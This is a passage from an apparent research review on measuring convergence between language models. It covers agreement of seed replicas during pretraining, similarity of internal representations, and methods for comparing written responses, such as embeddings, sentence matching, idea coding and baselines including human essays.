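If two models choose evenly among four options, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, so agreement on 62.5% gives a κ of 0.5. On two sets of science questions, κ between replicas peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the peak is an artefact of all the models initially choosing the same wrong answer.

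Each model was also compared with its own final checkpoint. At step 1,000, this agreement (κ) was only about 0.5, lower than the model's agreement with its replicas. This supports the suspicion that the early agreement between replicas was temporary. Later in training, each model's answers kept getting closer to its final answers, but no closer to those of the other replicas.

These results differ from Fehlauer and colleagues' in that the peak comes later, when the next-token probabilities are already diverging, and there is no late recovery. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice answer records only which option ranks highest, so two replicas' probabilities can move closer together without changing either one's choice. Accuracy also complicates the comparison, because any two models that answer a question correctly give the same answer.

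Chang and colleagues found a late recovery in agreement using surprisals. Their five models each had 124 million parameters and differed in initial weights and data order. The correlation between runs peaked almost exactly when the models matched word frequencies. It then fell until the models resembled a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from the four before it, and rose from there until the end of training. Fehlauer and colleagues found the same order of events, but the dip here looks much milder, since the correlation stayed above 0.95 throughout.

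The timing differs in both steps and tokens. The predictions of Chang and colleagues' models were closest to word frequencies at about step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. The Pythia replicas finished their sharp convergence at step 256, after more than 500 million tokens.

Chang and colleagues also tracked the surprisal of a million tokens during training. A typical token's surprisal curve in one run was more similar to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Sudden gains and losses also occurred at similar points across runs. The runs processed the data in different orders, so the text in particular batches can't explain these shared changes. Runs that disagree about a prediction may still have learned it in much the same way.

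Michaelov and colleagues found that models' predictions first follow word frequency, then shift towards 5-gram probabilities, and finally change more slowly. These three behavioural phases appeared in every architecture and corpus they tested, and in models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the Parc models, the correlation between word log-probabilities was at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards, even across architectures.

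Passing through the same phases doesn't guarantee that two models make the same predictions. Suppose that one weighted combination of word statistics explains a share R² of the variation in both models' log-probabilities. The correlation between the models must then be at least

2R² − 1.

When R² reaches 0.98, its highest early peak, the correlation must be at least 0.96. For the largest models, R² later falls to roughly 0.5, and the formula then allows a correlation as low as 0. These models probably agree far more than that, but the shared phases don't prove it. Shared word statistics can therefore explain most of the early agreement between models, but much less of any agreement at the end of pretraining.

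Michaelov and colleagues also replaced the word counts from each model's own corpus with counts from the other corpus, and the fit hardly changed. The Pile and OpenWebText evidently have similar statistics for word sequences this short, which helps explain how models trained on different collections could learn to make similar next-word predictions.

No divergence curve seems to have been published for replicas larger than 410 million parameters. Training even one large model is expensive, and *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that pretraining comparisons at the billion-parameter scale rarely include several independent seeds.

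*Physics of Language Models* (2025) gives indirect evidence from eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights differed. If two models score 60% and 50% on a test, they must answer at least a tenth of the questions differently. So at this size, different initial weights are enough to produce different answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the answers of larger replicas converge during training.

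### Internal representations

Researchers can also compare the models' internal representations. A representation is the list of numbers a layer produces for a token, which later layers use to make the prediction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) claims that models' representations become more alike as the models improve. It argues that every additional example and task rules out some ways of representing the world, which leaves fewer that different models could learn.

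The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of X hold the first model's representation of one input, and each row of Y the second's, after subtracting the average from each column. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of representations is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it doesn't require the models to have the same vocabulary.

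CKA needs a baseline, however. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained models. Without a baseline, someone tracking CKA through training might report that models steadily diverge, when they have only lost the similarity they had before training.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) measures similarity between models that were each trained on a single language, first using sentences paired with their translations and then, as a control, using the same sentences with the pairing shuffled. The shuffled score reflects similarity due to the architecture and general properties of the text, so only the gap between the two scores reflects shared meaning. A researcher could repeat both measurements at each checkpoint.

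In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) come closest to showing when representations converge during training. They compared checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia with a finished Mamba model of the same size. For each of 10,000 tokens, they listed the ten other tokens with the most similar representations in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training, Pythia's lists already matched Mamba's about as well as they matched those of the finished Pythia. The overall shape of Pythia's representations took until about 25% of the way through training to settle.

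Representations and predictions seem to converge on different schedules. The lists of similar tokens had largely stopped converging by step 5,000, whereas the next-token probabilities of Fehlauer and colleagues' larger replicas kept converging long after that. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz could follow only one training run. Mamba had no public checkpoints, so they measured how quickly Pythia approached the finished Mamba model rather than how two models approach each other during training.

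Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much representations changed between successive checkpoints of the same run. The change was large from about step 1,000 to step 10,000 and then declined until the end of training. This pattern roughly follows the learning rate, so smaller updates may explain part of the late stability. The decline also shows only that each model is settling, not that different models are becoming more alike.

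Studies of replicas find similar overall organisation with different details. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports the same large-scale internal structure in four seeds of a small model, though the stages of training began at slightly different steps. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched the attention heads of finished replicas with up to 124 million parameters. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, varied much less between seeds than the heads did. Adding weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small, also made the heads more alike, so agreement depends partly on training settings.

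Similar representations don't guarantee similar answers. Usama and Chang studied finished, instruction-tuned models on reasoning problems and split each model's layers at the point where they could detect whether the model would answer correctly. The similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on questions they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered the same way (0.906). A rise in CKA during pretraining would therefore be weak evidence that the models' responses were converging.

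### Limits of seed replicas

Replicas learn from the same documents, so their agreement probably overstates how alike models from different developers would be. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared the representations of 25 models trained on five corpora. Average CKA was higher between models trained on the same corpus than between models trained on different corpora, by 0.06 in the first block of layers and about 0.33 in the later ones. Some of the corpora consisted of code and at least one of simple stories, so the gap would probably be smaller for models trained on two ordinary web collections. Even so, results from replicas can't be applied to models trained on different data without measuring this gap.

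The step from single tokens to whole responses is also uncertain. The divergence between two models' distributions over complete texts is the sum of their expected next-token divergences along the way:

KL(whole text) = E[Σₜ KL(next token at position t)],

where the average is over texts that the first model writes. Small differences can therefore add up over a long response. Fehlauer and colleagues used contexts from the Pile, which people wrote, so their averages don't show how quickly two models would drift apart when continuing their own text. There are signs that longer contexts make agreement harder. Chang and colleagues found slightly more variation between runs when the context was longer, and Bali and colleagues found that attention heads matched less well on longer prompts.

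The average divergence per token can also be low when two models disagree about the main idea. Suppose two models complete "Time is a" with a 40-token response whose first token determines the metaphor. One model assigns probability 0.9 to the river and 0.1 to the weaver, and the other does the reverse. The divergence at that token is 1.76 nats. If the models agree perfectly on the remaining 39 tokens once the metaphor is fixed, the average is only 0.044 nats per token, about half that of the worked example, but their responses use the same metaphor only 18% of the time. The metaphor here depends on a noun, and Fehlauer and colleagues' replicas agreed least on nouns.

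## Measuring how similar written responses are

Once a checkpoint can produce usable responses, researchers can compare the responses themselves. The result depends on how they collect the responses and which similarity measure they use, and two reasonable measures can show opposite trends.

### Collecting comparable responses

Every model has to answer the same prompts, several times each, under the same sampling settings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with 300 Infinity-Chat questions, 50 from each of six categories. They removed instructions about style and layout, because a prompt that asks for bullet points makes all the answers alike in layout. They then sampled responses from 18 models at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, the same settings Jiang and colleagues used.

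If each model answers a prompt n times, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of responses within a model and n² pairs between two models. With 30 responses per model, there are 435 pairs within each model and 900 between them. Averaging the distance over the pairs for each prompt, and then over prompts, gives a within-model distance and a between-model distance. The 900 pairs aren't independent observations because they come from 60 responses to the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues therefore estimate sampling error by randomly resampling whole prompts, rather than pairs, thousands of times.

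Broken outputs need to be removed before similarity is measured. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to discard responses that were off topic, cut short, or contained leaked text such as system logs. They kept only the 279 prompts for which every model still had at least 30 valid responses. The filter removed 1.5% of responses from the finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, but 24% from its base model in one prompt format.

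A difference of that size can produce a false trend. Suppose two valid responses have a similarity of 0.8 and any pair with a broken response has 0.1. If 24% of each model's responses are broken, the unfiltered average is

0.76² × 0.8 + (1 − 0.76²) × 0.1 ≈ 0.50.

If only 1.5% of responses are broken, the similarity is about 0.78. The models would appear to converge strongly during training when they had only stopped producing broken responses. Filtering these out removes this effect but can introduce another, since a strict filter may also discard unusual answers that were fine. The share of discarded responses is worth plotting next to the similarity curve.

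### Temperature and response length

Lowering the temperature makes each model more repetitive, but it can make two models more or less alike, because it exaggerates both small similarities and small differences between their probabilities. Suppose the first noun decides the metaphor, and two models each produce the river with probability 0.6 and the weaver with probability 0.4. At temperature 1 they match 52% of the time. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so both models write about a river every time. If the second model's probabilities were reversed, the two would match 48% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0.

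The effect of sampling settings on measured similarity varies by model and task. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) covers 20 combinations of temperature and top-p for a set of OLMo models. Only the SFT model's self-similarity score changed appreciably, falling from 99.2 at a temperature of 0.2 to 76.9 at 1.0. The gap in repetition between that model and the others therefore depends on the temperature, which affects comparisons between training stages. Top-p had no consistent effect.

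In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 1 increased the number of functionally different responses from 1.25 to 2.55 in one category of task, but only from 1.02 to 1.13 in another. Style seems less sensitive to temperature. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic difference between temperatures 0 and 1 in either language it covers. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found that vocabulary was at least as varied at 1 as at 0, with one exception.

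Very high temperatures don't solve the problem of repetitive answers. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which several models interact. At a temperature of 2, the text became less coherent, and separate runs were unexpectedly alike for some model families. A temperature of 1 is a natural default because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The temperature has to stay the same at every checkpoint, whichever value is used.

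Response length can also distort the comparison. Two long answers may look more alike than two short ones because each has room for most of the points that any answer to the question would make. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tests this in 13 languages by comparing the similarity of two answers from one model with that of answers from two people. The models wrote about four times as much as the people. Their answers were more alike than the people's by 0.143 on the cosine scale at full length and by 0.134 after the researchers capped the length, so length explained little of the gap. The choice of embedding model mattered more, since the gap was 0.200 with the study's main embedding model, which this test didn't use. The test covers only repetition within a model, and length could matter more for agreement between models.

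Schaeffer and colleagues ruled out length in a different way. They reworded requests for metaphors to get more varied answers, and the median length ranged from 0.74 to 3 times the original. The wording that increased variety most also produced the shortest responses, so extra length can't have caused that increase. In a study of checkpoints, the simplest check is to cut all responses to the same number of words and see whether the curve keeps its shape.

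### Comparing whole responses by embedding

Embedding similarity is cheap and works for any kind of text, which is why most studies of convergence use it. It also mixes repetition with agreement in a way that can be written down exactly. If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine between the responses of models A and B to a prompt is

|a| × |b| × cos θ,

where a and b are the average vectors of the two models' responses and θ is the angle between them. The length of a model's average vector measures its repetition: it is close to 1 if all its responses point the same way, and shorter if they spread out. The average cosine between two models can therefore rise because either model repeats itself more, even if θ stays the same.

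Dividing by the two lengths isolates the angle. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jiang and colleagues' averages give roughly 0.75 / √(0.88 × 0.89) ≈ 0.85. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly separate the variation within each model's responses from the difference between models' typical responses. When they asked 15 models for less clichéd metaphors, each model's responses became more varied, but the models' average vectors moved no further apart on the cosine-based measure.

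An embedding mostly captures the topic of a response. Qiu and colleagues compare two answers to a request for an example of a linear graph, which is a set of points joined in a line. One answer correctly states that the end points have a single neighbour, while the other states that every point has two, which would close the line into a loop. The answers also differ in form, as one has several sections with headings and the other is a short explanation. The cosine similarity of their embeddings is 0.852, above the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues treat as high, yet human annotators rated the pair's overall similarity 2 out of 5.

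The average also doesn't show how the responses are distributed. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a mean of 0.8 could equally come from a model that nearly always uses one idea and sometimes a very different one, or from a model that always gives the same idea in loosely varied wording.

Scores from different embedding models aren't comparable either. On Infinity-Chat prompts, the average distance between different language models' responses (1 minus cosine similarity) is 0.176 in Qiu and colleagues' study and over 0.3 in another recent study that used a different embedding model. A researcher who switches embedding models halfway through a training run could create a jump in the scores larger than most reported trends.

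### Matching sentences and words

A finer comparison looks for each sentence of one response in the other. Qiu and colleagues call their version InfoMatch. For every sentence in response A, it takes the highest cosine with any sentence in response B, and averages these values to give P. Doing the same from B to A gives R. The score is their harmonic mean,

2PR / (P + R).

Suppose A has two sentences and B has three. The first sentence of A has cosines of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 with those of B, and the second has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. Then P is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75, R is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.63, and the score is about 0.69. The third sentence of B lowers the score because neither sentence of A matches it closely. Sentence order doesn't affect the score. InfoMatch can fail to match a point that one response makes in a single sentence and the other spreads over three. It also inherits the weaknesses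 of the embedding model used to compare the sentences.

Word-overlap measures need no embedding model. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share and penalises a text that is too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2L / (m + n).

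By this formula, "time is a thief" and "time is a healer" score 0.75 because they share three words in order, although they express opposite ideas. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow past like a stream" express a similar idea but share only "a", so they score 0.18. Overlap measures are therefore poor at detecting shared ideas but very good at detecting shared phrases, such as the iPhone slogan that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced. They also depend on length. If a 50-word answer appears in full inside a 200-word one, ROUGE-L is only 0.4.

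### Coding the main idea

The most direct approach is to record what each response proposes, ignoring its wording. For a metaphor about time, a person or a language model reads the response and writes down what it compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 do this for 750 responses from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offer several metaphors.

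They also coded 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, so the weaver was not the second main cluster that *Artificial Hivemind* had described. This correction makes the agreement on the river look stronger, and it would have been hard to make using embeddings alone.

Coding gives the share of each model's responses that use each idea (pᵢ for model A and qᵢ for model B), and with it the match probability between the models, M = Σpᵢqᵢ. Take two invented models:

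| Idea | Model A | Model B | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Weaver | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Thief | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

Two responses from model A match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, as do two responses from model B. Both models are highly repetitive, but a response from A matches one from B with a probability of only 0.17.

Embeddings would make this difference look smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt with different ideas have a median cosine similarity of about 0.70, which matters when choosing a baseline. If pairs with the same idea averaged 0.85, the invented models' average similarity would be 0.80 within each model and 0.73 between models. A fourfold difference in how often responses match would become a difference of 0.07 in cosine similarity, and the similarity between models would fall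 within the range that Jiang and colleagues reported for real models.

Researchers shouldn't pool the models before calculating. In the pooled responses from the two invented models, the river and the thief each appear 45% of the time, and two random responses match with probability 0.415. This is the average of the probability within each model (0.66) and the probability between them (0.17), so it measures neither repetition nor agreement. Researchers also shouldn't count a response as matching itself when they compare responses from the same model. If 10 responses contain eight rivers, one weaver and one thief, there are 90 ordered pairs after excluding each response's pairing with itself, and 56 of them match, or 62%. Squaring the shares and adding them includes those self-pairings and gives 66%. This error shrinks as the number of samples grows, and it doesn't affect pairs from different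 models.

Another common summary is the effective number of ideas,

exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ),

which is 2 for two equally common ideas. One idea with 88% of the responses and twelve others with 1% each also give about 1.9, though the two cases are very different. Their match probabilities, 0.5 and 0.78, tell them apart. The effective number is still useful for following rare ideas, because the match probability barely registers their disappearance.

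Responses that list several ideas are awkward to code. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 132 of the 750 responses listed several metaphors, and most of these came from five of the models. If every listed idea counts in full, the shares add up to more than 1 and M can exceed 1, so it is no longer a probability. If a response splits its weight among its ideas, two models that always list the river and the thief match only half the time, even though their lists are identical. The cleanest solution is to calculate M from responses that give one idea and to report the share of lists separately. With the lists removed, the effective number of metaphors fell from 6.23 to 1.86 and the river's share rose to 85.1%, so almost all of the apparent variety had come from the lists. A training stage that teaches a model to offer options could therefore look like a gain in diversity.

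Coding also depends on how finely the coder divides the ideas. M is lower if "river" and "stream" have separate labels than if they share one, so the list of labels has to stay fixed across checkpoints. Longer answers often have no single main idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues coded metaphors on twelve topics, the coder could not classify 20% of responses to the plain request and 39% to 45% of responses to the strongest rewordings. The most common idea's share fell from 0.39 to about 0.19 of all responses, but only from 0.48 to about 0.35 of those the coder could classify. Much of the drop in its share of all responses therefore came from the increase in unclassified responses.

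A language model that codes responses may also be biased toward text that resembles its own. Schaeffer and colleagues' coder was not one of the 15 models they compared, but six of those models came from the same developer as the coder. Having people code a random sample and checking how often they agree with the model would give some protection against this bias.

### Which measures agree with human readers?

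Qiu and colleagues had three human annotators rate the similarity of each of 90 pairs of responses from 1 to 5. A day later, the annotators rated the same pairs separately for similarity in meaning (what the responses say) and form (how they are written). The overall ratings mainly followed meaning, but form also contributed independently.

Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with judged similarity in meaning, lower than sentence matching (0.606), BLEU (0.538) and ROUGE-L (0.525). Its correlation with judged similarity in form was only 0.140, while a measure of whether both responses used a list reached 0.590. Opening pleasantries didn't predict either judgement, so a change in them may matter little to readers.

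The ranking of the measures is less certain than it appears from these numbers. With 90 pairs, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.59 for whole-response embeddings and from 0.46 to 0.72 for sentence matching. The researchers also edited some responses to vary headings, lists and greetings. They computed the embeddings from the raw text but removed formatting marks before matching sentences, which may have favoured the sentence measure.

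The annotators often disagreed about meaning. Two annotators' ratings of it had an average correlation of only 0.445, compared with 0.688 for form. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of three such ratings has a reliability of about 0.71, so even a perfect measure of meaning would be expected to correlate with that mean at only about 0.84. Compared with 0.84, sentence matching does fairly well and embeddings do rather badly.

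Schaeffer and colleagues go further and argue that no measure of similarity in meaning has been validated on the kinds of prompts and numbers of responses now in use. They propose collecting human judgements on matched sets of responses to see which measure tracks them. Qiu and colleagues' study is a small step in this direction, but it covers only finished models, and a measure that works on their fluent answers could fail on the rougher output of an early checkpoint.

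### Putting 25 metrics on one scale

Qiu and colleagues used 25 metrics in all, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. One metric counts characters and another is a cosine, so the raw distances can't be compared. They therefore define a normalised score,

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra),

where D_intra is the average distance between responses from one model to the same prompt, D_inter is the distance between responses from different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between responses drawn at random from all models and prompts. N is 1 if another model's response is as close as a second response from the same model. It is 0 if it is no closer than a random response.

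For embeddings the calculation is

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) ≈ 0.905,

the highest score of the 25. Sentence matching scores 0.805, ROUGE-L 0.505 and BLEU 0.341, so the models mostly make similar points in different words. The lowest score belongs to closing phrases, which record whether a response ends with a formula such as an offer of further help:

N = (0.327 − 0.304) / (0.327 − 0.100) ≈ 0.101.

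Some models habitually end their responses with an offer and others don't. Two responses from the same model differ in whether they end with an offer 10% of the time, compared with 30% for two responses from different models, which is almost as often as random pairs differ.

The contrast between 0.905 and 0.101 is partly built into the formula. With 18 models, a random pair of responses comes from the same model one time in 18. If a habit depends only on the model and never on the prompt, D_random is a weighted average of D_intra and D_inter, and the formula gives N = −1/17, or about −0.06, no matter how much the models differ. A score near 0 therefore indicates a habit that belongs to the model rather than the prompt. Embeddings tend to score high because responses to unrelated prompts are so far apart (0.895) that almost any two answers to the same question look close by comparison.

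Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for habits of this kind, and treat N only as a relative ranking. N would also be a poor measure to follow through training. If D_intra for embeddings fell from 0.101 to 0.05 and nothing else changed, N would drop from 0.905 to 0.85. This would look like the models had diverged, even though each had only become more repetitive. Qiu and colleagues use the raw distances within and between models for trends.

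### When the measure decides the trend

Two studies have examined whether models are becoming more alike from one generation to the next. For *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 Infinity-Chat prompts and 10 prompts from the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which participants list unusual uses for an everyday object. The researchers grouped the release months into nine periods and measured embedding distances between models from different providers within each period.

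The distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Infinity-Chat. To keep families with many models from dominating the results, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period. The slope was negative every time, averaging −0.014 per period on the Alternate Uses Task and −0.0017 on Infinity-Chat. The downward trend therefore doesn't depend on a few particular models, though the change is small on ordinary prompts.

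Each model answered each prompt only once, so we can estimate the distance between different models' responses but not between repeated responses from the same model. Some of the decline could therefore come from newer models becoming more repetitive, without any change in the angle between their average responses. For the Alternate Uses Task, Patel and colleagues also embedded each model's list of uses as a single text. Two lists can get closer because they contain the same uses, or because both have become longer and cover more of the obvious ones.

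Qiu and colleagues compared five families of open models, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite, with one model per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. They also found that embedding distance between models fell, by 10%. Most of their other measures of meaning moved the other way:

| Measure | Correlation with judged meaning | Normalised score | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
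|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.417 | 0.905 | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | 0.606 | 0.805 | +9.6% |
| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.341 | +1.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.525 | 0.505 | +3.2% |
| Response length | 0.217 | 0.433 | +31.5% |
| Use of lists | 0.161 | 0.700 | −39.8% |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.101 | +169.0% |

Of the 25 metrics, 21 changed significantly between models, and 14 of those showed the models moving apart. Within models, 22 changed significantly and 17 showed more repetition. For example, responses from the same model became more alike in word frequency, which measures how common their words are, while responses from different models became less alike. The average distance on this metric fell from 0.097 to 0.080 within models and rose from 0.138 to 0.183 between them.

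These counts give every metric equal weight, even though many of the metrics overlap and several track habits that readers barely notice. The significance test resamples the prompts but keeps the same five models per year, so it doesn't show whether five other model families would give the same result. The models also differ in size and design from year to year, and Qiu and colleagues describe the trends without attributing them to a cause.

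Both studies find that whole-response embeddings have moved closer together, so they don't contradict each other. But embeddings and finer measures give different results, for at least two possible reasons. Newer models may cover the same themes with different specific points, which would show up as convergence in embeddings and divergence in sentence matching. Alternatively, the widening gap in response length may account for some of the rise in sentence-level distance, because a longer answer contains sentences with no counterpart in a shorter one. Repeating the sentence comparison on responses of equal length would help to separate these explanations.

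Neither study coded main ideas, so it is still unknown whether models released in 2026 choose the same metaphor, slogan or piece of advice more often than those from 2024. A person who consults several models would care about this kind of agreement most.

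## Setting a baseline and dating the onset

A cosine similarity of 0.8 between two models' responses can be judged high or low only against a baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a language, and often a length and a tone, so they look fairly similar even when they come from unrelated sources. To claim convergence, a researcher needs to estimate how similar the answers would be without it. To date the onset, the researcher needs that estimate at every checkpoint and a rule for deciding when the measured similarity has exceeded it.

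### Choosing the comparison pairs

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for pairs of responses to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with responses from 43 models, shared by the original team, and found a median cosine of about 0.11, with only about one pair in 2,000 above 0.8. This comparison makes 0.8 look more remarkable than it should, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt, even from two people, would be more alike than a typical unrelated pair. Such a pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

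Schaeffer and colleagues propose a stricter baseline: pairs of responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. To find these pairs, they clustered the embeddings of responses to 50 prompts and paired responses from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they instead had Claude Fable 5 sort 100 responses per prompt by main idea, using only the text. The clustering method is partly circular because the same embeddings define the clusters and measure the similarity, but the two methods give close median similarities.

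| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, as Jiang and colleagues report | – | 81% | 61.2% |

An effect remains under the stricter baseline, with same-prompt pairs in general exceeding 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1.5. The figures in the last row come from an experiment with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, though Schaeffer and colleagues note that the figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high. Their comparison pools pairs from the same model with pairs from different models, so some of the excess could be repetition within a single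 model.

The table gives a rough lower limit on how many pairs share an idea. Let s be the share of same-prompt pairs with the same idea. If every one of those pairs scored above 0.8, then

s + (1 − s) × 0.20 = 0.612,

and s is about 0.51. With the 32% from clustering, s is about 0.43. If fewer of the same-idea pairs score above 0.8, s has to be higher. The two sets of responses aren't perfectly comparable, but on these numbers at least two in five pairs share an idea.

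The baseline also differs between prompts. Under clustering, the typical similarity of different-idea pairs ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another, and exceeded 0.8 for 11 of the 50 prompts. A score of 0.8 would be exceptional for some prompts and below the baseline for others, so each prompt needs its own baseline subtracted. Even then, cosine similarity is a weak guide to whether two responses share an idea. A same-idea pair has a higher cosine than a different-idea pair only about 73% of the time.

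In a training run, the baseline should come from the same checkpoints as the scores. Suppose the average similarity between two models rises from 0.50 to 0.78 during pretraining, while the similarity of their different-idea pairs rises from 0.45 to 0.71 because both models learn to write complete, relevant answers. Raw similarity has risen by 0.28, but the excess over the baseline has only gone from 0.05 to 0.07. If m₁ is the average cosine of same-idea pairs and m₀ that of different-idea pairs, the excess is

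s × (m₁ − m₀),

so it can grow because the models share more ideas or because they express shared ideas more alike. Coding the ideas directly shows which.

Qiu and colleagues respond to the criticism differently. They compare distances between models with distances within each model on the same prompt, which largely cancels out the effects of topic, language and length. This comparison measures how close two models are to being interchangeable, but not how far they are from having nothing in common.

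Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight of 25 models, but this finding has no baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote a response. Eight is closer to one, the count if every model kept to its own answers, but nobody has worked out the count for 25 writers with varied ideas.

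Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026, only weeks after the critique appeared.

### The time metaphors re-examined

The weaver's small share of the original responses is one reason to doubt Jiang and colleagues' two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues also question the plot itself, which reduces the embeddings' many dimensions to two. In their own sample, the two plotted dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and embedding model. Three clustering methods found 4, 5 and more than 40 clusters in the 43 models' original responses. These counts differ too much to show how many ideas the responses contain, but none of the methods produced two clusters.

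Among the 1,995 original responses that offered exactly one metaphor, 92% used the river, so two responses drawn at random from that pool would both use it about 85% of the time.

Time is an unusually favourable example, though, so a checkpoint study that used only the time prompt would be tracking a near-extreme case. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues chose before collecting data, time produced the most repetitive responses within each model, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 compared with 0.74 for food. The most common idea accounted for 68% of sampled responses about time and 23% of those about nature.

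The two teams also disagree about whether the evidence shows that training needs to change. Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling left most of the similarity in place and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods, and that the original paper tests no change to training. They add that rarer metaphors already appear under the plain prompt, so a user might draw them out without retraining. Their reworded prompts lowered the share of the most common idea, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which was not statistically significant.

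### Human answers as a baseline

People might choose the river metaphor as often as models do. It goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so models that favour it may be reproducing what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through crowdsourcing, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions and left them out.

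Published essays are one way around that problem. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) collected 1,039 essays from 195 *New York Times* debates in which several writers answered the same question. Five models from different companies then answered the same questions. A language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments overlapped, and the researchers kept one representative argument per model. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments.

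A larger group gives each argument more chances to find a match, so Kim, Chang and colleagues compare samples of equal size. If an argument matches d others in a group of n, the probability that a random sample of m arguments containing it includes no match is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, two of the nine writers argued for keeping essential hygiene but giving up on total sterility. In a sample of five, each of those two arguments counts as unique with probability 35/70, or one half. All five models made the same argument, so for them the probability is 0.

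Labelling errors can't easily explain a gap this large. The judging model agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of 100 test pairs about whether two arguments substantially overlapped. In longer essays from *Boston Review*, the gap was smaller but still wide, with 78.6% of people's arguments being unique, compared with 18.4% of models' arguments.

The human writers are a demanding comparison, however, because a newspaper invited them, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to invite people who disagree. The models' essays had no similar source of variety. When Kim, Chang and colleagues asked each model for a varied set of essays, the share of unique arguments within a model's own set rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. A fair baseline would give people and models the same instructions.

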